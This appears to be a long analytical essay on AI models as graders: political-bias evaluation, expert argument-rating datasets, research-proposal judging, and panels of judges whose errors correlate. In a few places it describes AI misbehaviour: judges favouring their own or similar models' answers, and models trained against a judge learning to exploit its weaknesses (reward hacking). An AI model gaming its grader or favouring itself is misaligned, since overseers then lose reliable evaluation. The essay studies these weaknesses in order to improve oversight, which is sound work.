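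Anthropic repeated part of the test with other graders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual verdicts about even-handedness and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders reached 85% agreement in a similar exercise, and Anthropic concludes that the models were more consistent than people.

These figures don't correct for chance agreement. If two graders each called 90% of pairs even-handed, 92% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.56. The post also doesn't report how often the AI graders agreed with people.

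GPT-5 and Claude differed most when grading Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer was polite but avoided the request, or in which one side got a noticeably better argument, while Claude marked these pairs as uneven. Anthropic suggests that the two graders may have weighted parts of the same instructions differently.

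OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar test with about 500 questions. GPT-5 Thinking graded answers for five kinds of bias, including one-sided coverage and political opinions that the chatbot presented as its own. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. It checked the grader against reference answers written as examples of objectivity, but doesn't report results from a second grader or how often the grader agreed with people. Even the reference answers didn't get a perfect score. Either they fell short of OpenAI's standard, or the grader marked bias where the test's designers saw none.

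Graders from different companies can agree with each other and still share a bias. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used Grok, GPT and Claude models with different political leanings as judges, and they agreed closely (kappa 0.84 to 0.91). On a scale where positive numbers mean left-leaning, they gave a left-wing answer an average of 50.1, a right-wing answer −62.3 and a balanced answer 15.5. The judges may all score answers too far left, or the "balanced" answer may actually have leaned slightly left, and one answer isn't enough to tell which.

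Both companies focused on US politics. OpenAI says that early results show the same main kinds of bias in other regions. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) tested 13 models and found that their standard test captured the American divide between conservatives and progressives, while versions set in non-Western countries revealed religious and colonial divisions. Both findings could be right, because one-sided coverage can happen anywhere, but a judge can spot it only if it can identify the local sides.

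### Consistency and borrowed premises

Supporters of AI judges can point out that a model applies the same instructions to thousands of answers without getting tired, and that a developer can tell it to grade from an outlook other than its own.

AI judges seem to score more consistently when the question is narrow. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that slight changes to the scoring prompt can change a judge's score for the same answer. *Poli-Bias* (2026) had judges look for specific inconsistencies in how models treated countries in international conflicts. Two judges ranked the models consistently, and hiding the countries' names had only a minor effect on the scores. A judge biased for or against particular countries should have been more sensitive to the names.

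AI judges can partly adopt another outlook. In *Jury Duty*, their scores differed from the matching group's by an average of 0.81 points when the assigned persona came from the same culture as the picture, and by 1.09 points when it didn't. But to answer as a typical Chinese person, a judge has to know what Chinese people tend to like. Grading an argument on the stated assumption that children owe their parents care may be easier, because the instructions supply the premise. GPT-5 mostly managed something similar when it graded answers against reference answers that were false.

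Such instructions help only if the developer knows which premise to supply. A developer who sees nothing unusual in a picture of a convenience-store meal won't think to tell the judge how people in China regard the food.

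## Whether experts can score an argument apart from its premises

A developer who doesn't know which premise to give a grader could instead ask the grader to ignore an argument's premises and score only how well it is argued. People often fail to follow this instruction even in the logic problems that reveal belief bias, where its meaning is clear. For most serious arguments its meaning is unclear, because a good argument also needs plausible premises.

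The difficulty is greatest when no experiment or calculation can show who was right and people have to rely heavily on argument. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) calls work on such questions "conceptual reasoning". Much of AI safety involves questions of this kind. As Cooper points out, there is no obvious precedent for reasoning about AI systems more capable than any human.

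### Scoring objections instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues built a dataset called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). It contains 560 short texts that take a position, 1,461 arguments against those positions, and 2,140 expert ratings of the arguments. The topics include ethics, decision theory, politics and AI risk.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) relies on the idea that people who disagree about a conclusion can still agree about the quality of an objection to it. Its example is utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most good overall. One objection is that people's intuitions about right and wrong depend on more than consequences. Another is that the theory has problems when the amounts of good are infinite. A committed utilitarian can accept that both objections are sensible, and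 a critic can accept that the second is nearly irrelevant to someone who defended the theory only for finite cases.

Raters score each objection from 0 to 1 on seven scales.

| Scale | What the rater estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the objection refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of the objection is true |
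| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can work out what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, starting from centrality × strength |

Suppose that, under some position, X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and either one would establish Z. The chance of Z is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. Refuting X would lower it to 50%, a loss of one third, so an objection to X has a centrality of about 0.33. If the objection only halves the chance that X is true, its strength is 0.5. The product of centrality and strength is about 0.17, so the objection should lower a reader's confidence in Z by about a sixth.

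The rater can do this calculation without deciding whether Z is true. Under the rubric, the rater scores the objection by how much it should move someone who started out convinced of the position, giving no credit for appeals to authority and little for disagreement alone.

One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what she believes. They gave between 0.95 and 1 to the objection that the second premise hides a moral claim, since calling all her beliefs true means endorsing her moral ones. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model,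 gave the first objection 0.9. A grader can see the difference between these objections without having a view on whether facts can ever imply moral conclusions.

### How the rater's premises return

The separation is harder for other objections. Under the rubric, raters who can't check a claim use their own estimate of how likely it is to be true. When an objection appeals to intuition, they combine their own reaction with a guess at how most people would react.

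Another position is that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The objection is that if someone is unfree to walk because their government removed their legs at birth, it would be odd not to say the same of someone born without legs. Four raters gave this objection overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. Cooper and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how compelling each rater found the example, and acknowledge that such intuitions often go together with a person's view of the conclusion.

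Background knowledge can also change a score. One objection in the dataset relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it makes a particular person worse off. Many people find this intuitive, but philosophers have raised serious problems for it. A rater who judges the objection at face value will score it higher than one who takes those problems into account, and the raters didn't always agree on which approach to take.

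Suppose the position in the elder-care case is that the daughter should take her father in because children owe their parents care. Graders with opposite views of filial duty could give the same score to the objection that he needs nursing she can't provide. They could also agree that an objection denying the duty is central, but they would probably disagree about its strength, because that depends on how plausible they find the duty. The rubric usefully confines their disagreement to one scale, but it doesn't determine whose score a developer should use.

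### Agreement before and after discussion

To test how well raters agree, Cooper and colleagues used 52 objections to 19 positions. Four researchers rated all the objections, and two others rated some. They first worked without seeing each other's ratings, then met for seven to eight hours to discuss them. They were supposed to revise a rating only because of a point about the argument, not merely because others disagreed.

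Ratings made before discussion were a fairly good guide to the group's eventual view. The researchers measured the distance between two sets of ratings as a weighted average of their differences across the scales. Initial ratings were 0.08 to 0.13 away from the group's final average, and final ratings were 0.06 to 0.07 away. Ratings by GPT-5, the best model at the time, were 0.17 away. The initial ratings also ranked competing objections in nearly the same order as the final average, although the sample was too small to measure this precisely.

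Some of the improvement didn't require discussion. Emery Cooper's first ratings were 0.123 from the final average. After she had checked most of them again, but before she saw the other researchers' ratings, the distance was 0.077. She had AI judges' ratings available while checking but found that they added little. This suggests that many of the initial differences were slips that a second look could correct. (The final average includes each rater's own final ratings, which makes everyone look somewhat closer to it.)

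Discussion reduced most of the large disagreements to 0.3 or less. The three that remained large were about how to interpret a text, the freedom example, and whether the position had already taken the objection into account. In the most encouraging case, raters closely agreed on the strength of an objection even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. The method depends on this kind of agreement, but this is a single case. A proper test would record what each rater believes about every conclusion, then check whether believers and sceptics give the same objections different scores.

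The four researchers who rated the whole test set also work together at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results.

The dataset has 2,140 ratings for 1,461 arguments, so more than half the arguments have only one rating, and agreement between raters can't be measured for them. Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, so that single rating is nearly always hers.

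Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because human ratings are noisy, the researchers estimate from how closely the experts agree that the best possible ratings would score about 85. This ceiling accounts for disagreement among the experts but not for any bias they share.

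### What a judge learns from one rater

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a 2026 attempt to train an AI model, Qwen 3.6-27B, to reproduce the LMCA ratings. The model read a position and an objection and predicted the expert's rating as a digit from 0 to 9. The researchers tested it on objections it hadn't seen in training. If it ranked two objections to the same position in the wrong order, they counted the gap between the human ratings as its error.

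Training reduced the error in all five splits of the data into training and test sets. It closed about half the gap between the original Qwen model and Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger judge. With longer training on one split, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.053.

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad objections. In one test set, the untrained model scored 29% of the bad objections written by AI models and 10% of those written by people at 0.9 or higher. After training, it scored none of them that high. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* acknowledges that the model could have learned just to distrust a fluent, confident style. The improvement persisted on reworded objections, so memorising the original wording can't explain it. Results on Mandarin translations were less consistent, and the trained model did worse than the untrained one in two of the five divisions.

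If a rater gives low scores to every objection that relies on a certain moral intuition, a judge that learns this habit will predict her ratings of new objections more accurately, because the same habit affects the test labels. The judge will keep that advantage when the objections are reworded or translated, because their premises stay the same. These tests therefore can't distinguish a judge that has learned to evaluate arguments from one that has partly learned what Cooper finds convincing. If her 0.35 were the label for the freedom objection, a judge that agreed with the other three raters would be scored as less accurate.

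The expert's outlook probably matters least for the very bad objections that account for most of the improvement, since people with different views can recognise an irrelevant or confused argument. To test its effect on the other objections, the researchers could recruit a second expert who rejects some of Cooper's conclusions, and check which expert the judge agrees with when their ratings differ.

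This matters more if the judge becomes a reward model, which the researchers suggest as a next step. They expect models trained against it to exploit its weaknesses. A model could then score higher by appealing to the rater's intuitions as well as by reasoning better.

### Why researchers disagree about proposals

Experts also have to judge which research is worth doing, often before anyone can know the results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers, from a pool of ten with six months to four years of experience in AI safety, scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and reported weak, medium or strong confidence. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements with their partners, and revised their own scores.

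Recordings of the discussions provide unusually direct evidence about why graders disagree. The table shows the main causes of 129 disagreements.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
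| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how well a proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other causes | 19% |

Differences in expectations, priorities and knowledge of earlier work, all forms of worldview mismatch, account for 53% of the disagreements. Misreading and confusing text account for 23%. Even among experts in the same field, mismatch seems to have caused more than twice as many disagreements as mistakes did.

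These shares are approximate. An AI model, Claude Fable 5, summarised the discussions, devised the categories and assigned each disagreement to one. Some researchers may also have defended a careless score by inventing a difference in priorities, much as Wu's participants explained choices they had never made.

Each of the three views of grader disagreement fits part of the table. Disagreement caused by misreading is noise, and a partner can correct it by pointing to the text. Different priorities may be legitimate. Different expectations usually concern facts, so at least one researcher may be wrong, but nobody can show which until someone does the research. In one discussion, a researcher defended a proposal as a simple and necessary first step, while her partner thought it lacked novelty. They understood each other's reasons, but neither changed their ranking.

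### What raised agreement from 53% to 68%

Baig and colleagues report that discussion, combined with keeping only strong-confidence judgments, raised agreement from 53% to 68%, compared with 50% for random choices. They compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, so persuasion within a pair would not by itself have raised the figure.

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
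|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The bottom row shows no overall gain from discussion. The headline figure compares all judgments before discussion with only the strong-confidence ones afterwards. Filtering for strong confidence alone would have raised agreement from 53% to 59%, so discussion accounts for at most the remaining nine points.

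Even that nine-point difference is uncertain. Leaving out ties, it comes from 70 comparisons before discussion and 58 after. Even if all the comparisons were independent, its standard error would be about 8.5 points. The set of strong-confidence judgments also changed between the two stages, because researchers could revise their confidence as well as their scores. Discussion may have improved some judgments, or it may have led researchers to stop calling their shakiest judgments strong. The second effect would be useful to a developer who wanted reliable labels, but it wouldn't mean that anyone had chosen better.

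One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 strong-confidence comparisons after discussion. Filtering and discussion together raised that researcher's agreement with the other pair only from 59% to 62%. The rest of the increase came from the six people who supplied the other 28 comparisons.

Baig and colleagues have some evidence that discussion did more than cancel random errors. They averaged each strong-confidence score given before discussion with the partner's score. This did not improve agreement, which was 57% with averaging and 59% without, while strong-confidence judgments made after discussion reached 68%. But this comparison is just as small.

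The fall among weak- and medium-confidence judgments may also be due to chance. Or the members of each pair could have come to agree with each other but settled on a different answer from the other pair. This could happen even if both pairs began with a similar mix of expectations, if the more persuasive member happened to hold a different expectation in each.

### Agreement among similar experts

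For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept strong-confidence judgments in which a researcher's scores for two proposals differed by at least two points. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. By their estimate, researchers from the other discussion pair agreed with these gold labels 77% of the time. They report 83% agreement on a more usual measure, which requires one researcher to have scored both proposals, but it covers only 50 of the pairs.

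Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models tested, at 60%, narrowly above chance. The experts had an advantage because they had discussed the proposals with a partner, and the models hadn't.

The models also seem to have used different criteria. Fable 5 matched 69% of the gold labels when the two proposals answered different research questions but only 31% when they answered the same one. When the question was the same, models often chose the proposal that answered it better, despite instructions not to focus on that. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five models by 17 points on those pairs.

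When Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal was more novel, the answers correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences. But the models' own preferences had little to do with novelty and closely followed how important they judged each proposal to be. Like the judges in *JudgeProfile*, the models could detect a quality that mattered to the people they were supposed to match, but they gave it less weight.

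A model that fails to match these researchers hasn't necessarily made worse choices. All ten researchers came from one AI safety fellowship and one research centre, and one of them supplied about 40% of the gold labels. People with similar training may share mistaken expectations about which techniques will work.

As an invented example, suppose these experts belong to a school of thought that favours one proposal in every pair. Each expert follows the school's view 87% of the time and departs from it at random the other 13% of the time. Two experts then agree 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13²). If the school is right about 90% of pairs, each expert chooses the better proposal about 80% of the time. If the school is right about only 60%, each expert chooses the better proposal 57% of the time, but they still agree with each other 77% of the time. In that case, a model that always chose the better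 proposal would match the experts' labels only 57% of the time and score below Fable 5.

Researchers could instead check judgments against later outcomes. *TastyBench* tests whether models can predict how quickly papers will collect citations, but says this is probably a flawed measure of good research. Citations also depend partly on the field's outlook. Researchers would get better evidence by carrying out both proposals in a pair, including some that the experts rejected, but this costs much more than asking for a score.

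### Checks that need no shared premises

Some tests avoid expert opinion on contested questions. The Conceptual Reasoning Index weights LMCA at 60%, and ACCoRD (a test of logical consistency) and DTBench (a test of decision theory) at 20% each. The highest realistic score is 91, because LMCA has an estimated ceiling of 85 and the other two have estimated ceilings of 100. Claude Opus 5 had the best score in August 2026, at 73.6. The same model scored 51% on TASTE, about what guessing would achieve, so a high score on the index does not guarantee agreement with a different group of experts about research proposals.

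ACCoRD asks separate copies of a model for related probabilities or preferences and checks whether the answers fit together. For example, the probability that A and B are both true can't be higher than the probability that A is true, and checking this doesn't require knowing whether A is true. Models generated nearly 14,000 such constraints, and the index uses the 567 that Cooper and colleagues checked and approved.

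*BaRDa* (2023), an earlier dataset, measures a similar kind of consistency: how often a model that rates the premises of a valid inference as true also rates the conclusion as true. It measures factual accuracy separately, because consistent beliefs can still be false. For example, a grader who thinks Los Angeles lies west of Reno, and therefore that the sun reaches its highest point later there, is consistent but wrong on both points. Correcting only one of those beliefs would make her less consistent, even though more of her beliefs would be true.

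DTBench measures skill at decision-theoretic reasoning separately from attitudes toward the competing theories. Decision theorists disagree about Newcomb's problem, in which a person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected the person to take that box alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already inside. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so usually find the million. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box receive an average of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for people who take both.

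A grader can work out what each theory recommends without deciding which theory is right. DTBench has 407 questions that test this skill and 130 about attitudes. Only the skill questions count towards the index, and Fable 5 answers 98% of them correctly.

A near-perfect skill score is weak evidence of a model's attitude. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory, a third contested theory, in all 100 samples. Attitudes can also change in training. Kimi K2.6 became 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct after playing games against copies of itself. DTBench doesn't test whether a model that understands a rival theory will grade arguments for it fairly.

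Computer-checked proofs offer the firmest separation between an argument and its grader. A proof checker is a program that verifies that every step follows from the stated axioms and definitions, so it will accept a valid proof even if every reader expected the theorem to be false. But it can't determine whether the formal statement captures what people meant. Cooper and colleagues use voting rules to distinguish the mathematical question of whether a set of conditions for a rule is contradictory from the conceptual question of whether those conditions describe a fair election.

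The same limit applies to the elder-care argument. A program could confirm that the daughter's obligation to take her father in follows from a precisely defined duty of care and a rule that ranks it above her career. A grader who rejects the duty could agree that the proof is valid and still recommend the care home.

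## Whether a panel of graders cancels the error

Developers who can't keep a grader's outlook from affecting its verdicts can combine the verdicts of several graders. If the graders tend to be wrong about different things, the others can outvote one that is wrong. How well this works depends less on the number of graders than on how often they are wrong about the same things.

### Why more votes should help

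The mathematical argument for panels is the Condorcet jury theorem (1785). For a question with two possible answers, if each voter is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the panel grows.

Suppose each judge is independently right 70% of the time. With three judges, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine judges, the majority is right 90% of the time, and with 101 it is almost always right.

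The theorem also implies that adding judges makes the majority less accurate when each judge is wrong more often than right. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 35% of the time and a majority vote of nine 27%. Judges that are accurate overall can still be wrong more often than right on questions that depend on a false belief most of them hold, so a larger panel is more likely to get those questions wrong.

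Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, made an early case for panels of AI judges. At the time, developers often used GPT-4 as the only judge. The researchers replaced it with three smaller models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) and combined their verdicts. The table shows chance-corrected agreement with human graders on whether answers matched a reference.

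| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets of questions at less than a seventh of the cost. But it was barely better than its best member, and on HotpotQA it was slightly worse. GPT-4 also did better with a different prompt. The researchers suspected that it was using background knowledge instead of the reference, and telling it not to "overthink" raised its agreement on Natural Questions to 0.725.

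The panel was better at reducing favouritism. On one set of questions, each model that served as a judge got its most generous score from itself. Averaging the judges' scores dilutes this bias because each judge favours a different model.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Judges that make the same mistakes add less information than their number suggests. To measure this, record each judge's error on a question as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let φ be the correlation between two judges' errors across many questions, and suppose that it is the same for every pair. If each judge's errors have variance σ², the average error of k judges has variance

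(1/k²) × [kσ² + k(k − 1)φσ²] = σ² × [1 + (k − 1)φ] / k.

The first term in the brackets comes from the judges individually, and the second from the overlap between pairs. The average of n independent judges would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

A panel of k judges is worth k votes if their errors are unrelated (φ = 0), but only one vote if their errors are identical (φ = 1).

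Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges. The panel was therefore equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. A tenth judge with the same correlation would add only 0.03. Adding more such judges could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

### Nine judges from seven companies

Kohli's judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They answered 1,000 questions from each of three language tests. In MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether the second of two short texts follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it is to choose the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each question, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. In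 a fourth test, RewardBench, the task is to choose the better of two chatbot answers, and the test has its own answer key.

Kohli then simulated what the panel would have scored if each judge had kept its own error pattern on questions of similar difficulty but erred independently of the other judges.

| Test | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Panel with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
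| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the three language tests, the panel fell about 8 to 22 percentage points short of what independent voting would have achieved. The best single judge beat the panel on three of the four tests and nearly tied with it on MNLI.

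Unanimity was also a poor guarantee of accuracy. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. A developer who sent only disputed answers to human reviewers would have missed all of those mistakes.

Changing the wording of the instructions or the order of the labels made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

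Giving better judges more weight barely helped either. Kohli tried one method that estimated each judge's reliability from how the judges agreed with one another, and another that weighted judges by their accuracy on questions with known answers. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one. A third method, which gave less weight to judges whose errors overlapped, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI.

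The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to panels, because identifying that judge requires the correct answers. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% on MNLI, so a developer who picked one at random would do 4.5 points worse than the panel on average. A panel is a reasonable way to protect against choosing a bad judge, but two or three members provide most of that protection.

### Errors against the majority of 100 people

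The three language tests count any answer other than the most common human answer as an error. On some questions that answer won narrowly, and a few questions ended in exact ties, such as 49 people for "neutral", 49 for "contradiction" and two for the remaining label. The dataset's software broke these ties by the order in which it had stored the labels. If nine judges all chose the other tied label, Kohli's method would record nine shared errors.

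On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, and 36 of these were among the third of questions that people disagreed on most. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half the people had chosen the official answer. On average, 35% of people agreed with the panel's "wrong" answer. The official answer to a contested question reflects the most popular outlook, so someone who thinks graders can legitimately differ would say that many of these judges had sided with a minority instead of making a mistake.

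Ambiguity doesn't explain everything. On the 179 MNLI questions where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared the votes of 32 AI judges on the same three language tests with the full spread of human answers, rather than with a single correct answer. If 60 people say yes and 40 say no, an ideal panel on this measure would split its votes in the same proportion. The panel matched the spread about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. A different panel of 32, judging whether online comments were toxic, did about as well as 1.5 people. On Kohli's measure, the first panel was worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes on the language tests, so more than tripling the number of judges gained almost nothing.

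Kohli estimates that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, roughly twice as many as the AI panel. This figure comes from a simulation that drew ten answers to each question at random from the 100 people's labels, so it describes a panel recruited from the whole pool. Ten people from one profession or political movement might be worth far fewer votes on questions that touch their shared beliefs. The measure of correctness also favours the human panel, because it was based on the same people's answers.

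### Why different makers don't guarantee different mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

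Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two models could choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict, even if they didn't learn the error from the same source. The cause hardly matters for a panel, because both votes count towards the same wrong answer either way.

Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge and graded the others against its answers. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, because they got credit for making the same mistakes. It deflated the scores of more accurate models, which lost marks for correct answers whenever the judge's own answer was wrong. A panel whose members make the same mistakes would penalise a more accurate model in the same way.

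*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) tested whether this affects real grading. The researchers measured how much more similar two models' answers were than their accuracy alone would produce. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If that continues, panels of the best available judges will become less independent as their members improve.

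Judges with different designs can still make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no reasoning. They took 84 of each model's most confident errors on rating scales and checked what three ordinary AI judges had said about the same items. The ordinary judges repeated 96.0% of Jev's errors and 86.5% of Decider's, compared with about 50% and 48% if the errors had been independent. Combining the judges' verdicts did not reliably beat the most accurate single judge.

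Many of Jev's confident errors were on items that had also divided the human raters. The judges may also have lacked something the raters knew. On essays by English learners, 36% of the human labels were in the top two levels of the scale, while Jev and the three ordinary judges put no more than about 4% of their scores there. Rao and Callison-Burch offer the exploratory explanation that the raters followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions. If they are right, adding more judges with the same instructions would repeat the error. The Decider came much closer to the raters on these essays, and nobody has explained why.

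### Pulling judges towards a consensus

Instead of counting votes, a developer can adjust each judge to agree more with the others. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) does this without human labels. Ten AI models compared one another's answers, and each judge's verdicts produced a rating for every model. A small neural network learned to adjust how much each verdict changed the ratings, so that every judge's ratings moved closer to the average of all ten.

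On 100 new prompts, the average correlation between a judge's ratings and people's ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81 after adjustment. The unadjusted average of all ten judges' ratings had a higher correlation, 0.89. This is good evidence that panels help when judges' biases differ. Some of these judges greatly overrated their own answers and others underrated them, so much of the error cancelled out.

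But agreement can increase while accuracy falls. The network normally factored in how closely each answer resembled what the judge had written. When the researchers removed that information, the judges agreed with each other slightly more, but their average correlation with people dropped to 0.51, below its starting value.

The method can also make a lone correct judge less accurate. The paper's simplified model moves each judge's score part of the way towards the average. Suppose the elder-care answer deserves 8 out of 10. Nine judges reject its premise and give it a 6, while one gives it an 8, for an average of 6.2. Moving every score halfway towards the average changes the 6s to 6.1 and the 8 to 7.1. This leaves the panel's average at 6.2 and no judge with the correct score.

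Zhang and colleagues prove that in this simplified model the judges' total error cannot increase. In the example it stays at 18 points. The nine judges were each off by 2 points before the adjustment, and afterwards they are each off by 1.9 and the tenth by 0.9, so the error has only spread more evenly. If five judges had been 2 points too high and five 2 points too low, the same adjustment would have halved the total. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that well-calibrated judges may become less accurate and that the method could reinforce a bias most judges share.

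### A premise that no member holds

If every grader rejects a premise or is unfamiliar with it, no way of combining their scores will recover the score the answer deserved. The error they have in common is the shared offset in the earlier averaging model.

A developer can't detect an error that all judges share from their scores alone, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Suppose three judges give the elder-care answer 5, 6 and 7. Their errors were −1, 0 and +1 if the answer deserved a 6, but −3, −2 and −1 if it deserved an 8. The scores and the disagreement between them are the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a developer needs evidence from outside the panel, such as a map, a proof checker or a grader known to hold the missing premise.

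Checking for contradictions helps in part. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater than 72. If two judges accept both claims, they must share an error, and the check reveals it without an answer key. But if both judges accept only the false claim, the check can't distinguish them from two judges that accept only the true one. For example, a panel that firmly believes Los Angeles is west of Reno would pass, although Los Angeles is east of Reno.

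### Choosing members by their errors

Developers often try to make a panel independent by picking models from different companies. In Kohli's data, errors correlated at about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, and the closest pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven companies reduced the panel's worth from 2.18 votes to 1.93.

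Gorbett and colleagues explain why a modest fall in correlation achieves so little. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept the same one is

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each of two judges accepts 20% of false claims. Reducing the correlation between their errors (φ) from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both accept a false claim from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping φ at 0.36 but reducing each judge's error rate to 15% lowers that chance to 6.8%. The researchers found the same fall in correlation when they paired models from different families and read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the researchers read the verdicts another way.

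A better method is to test candidate judges on questions with known answers and choose the combination whose mistakes overlap least. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced at most two. In all eight cases, they found a panel with more varied errors that was also 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate. The judges they removed ranked among the top six individually, while the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The strongest judges had been making overlapping mistakes. The gains are small, and the researchers chose and scored the panels on the same questions, so some of the improvement may be luck.

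Even correlations between pairs can mislead. In this invented example, two panels of three judges answer four questions.

| Question | Wrong in panel 1 | Wrong in panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | Nobody |
| 2 | A | B and C |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | A and B |

In both panels, each judge is wrong half the time and the errors of any two judges are uncorrelated, so the formula gives three effective votes. Yet the majority is right on three of the four questions in panel 1 and only one in panel 2. On every question, at least one judge in panel 2 is right. A method that identified that judge each time would score 100%, while no method of choosing among panel 1's answers could score more than 75%.

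Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, recommends measuring this ceiling directly, by counting how often every member is wrong at once. On 330 maths problems, 67 models all failed on 5.2%, more than twice the rate that their pairwise correlations predicted. (When 67 models all miss a problem, the answer key also deserves a second look.)

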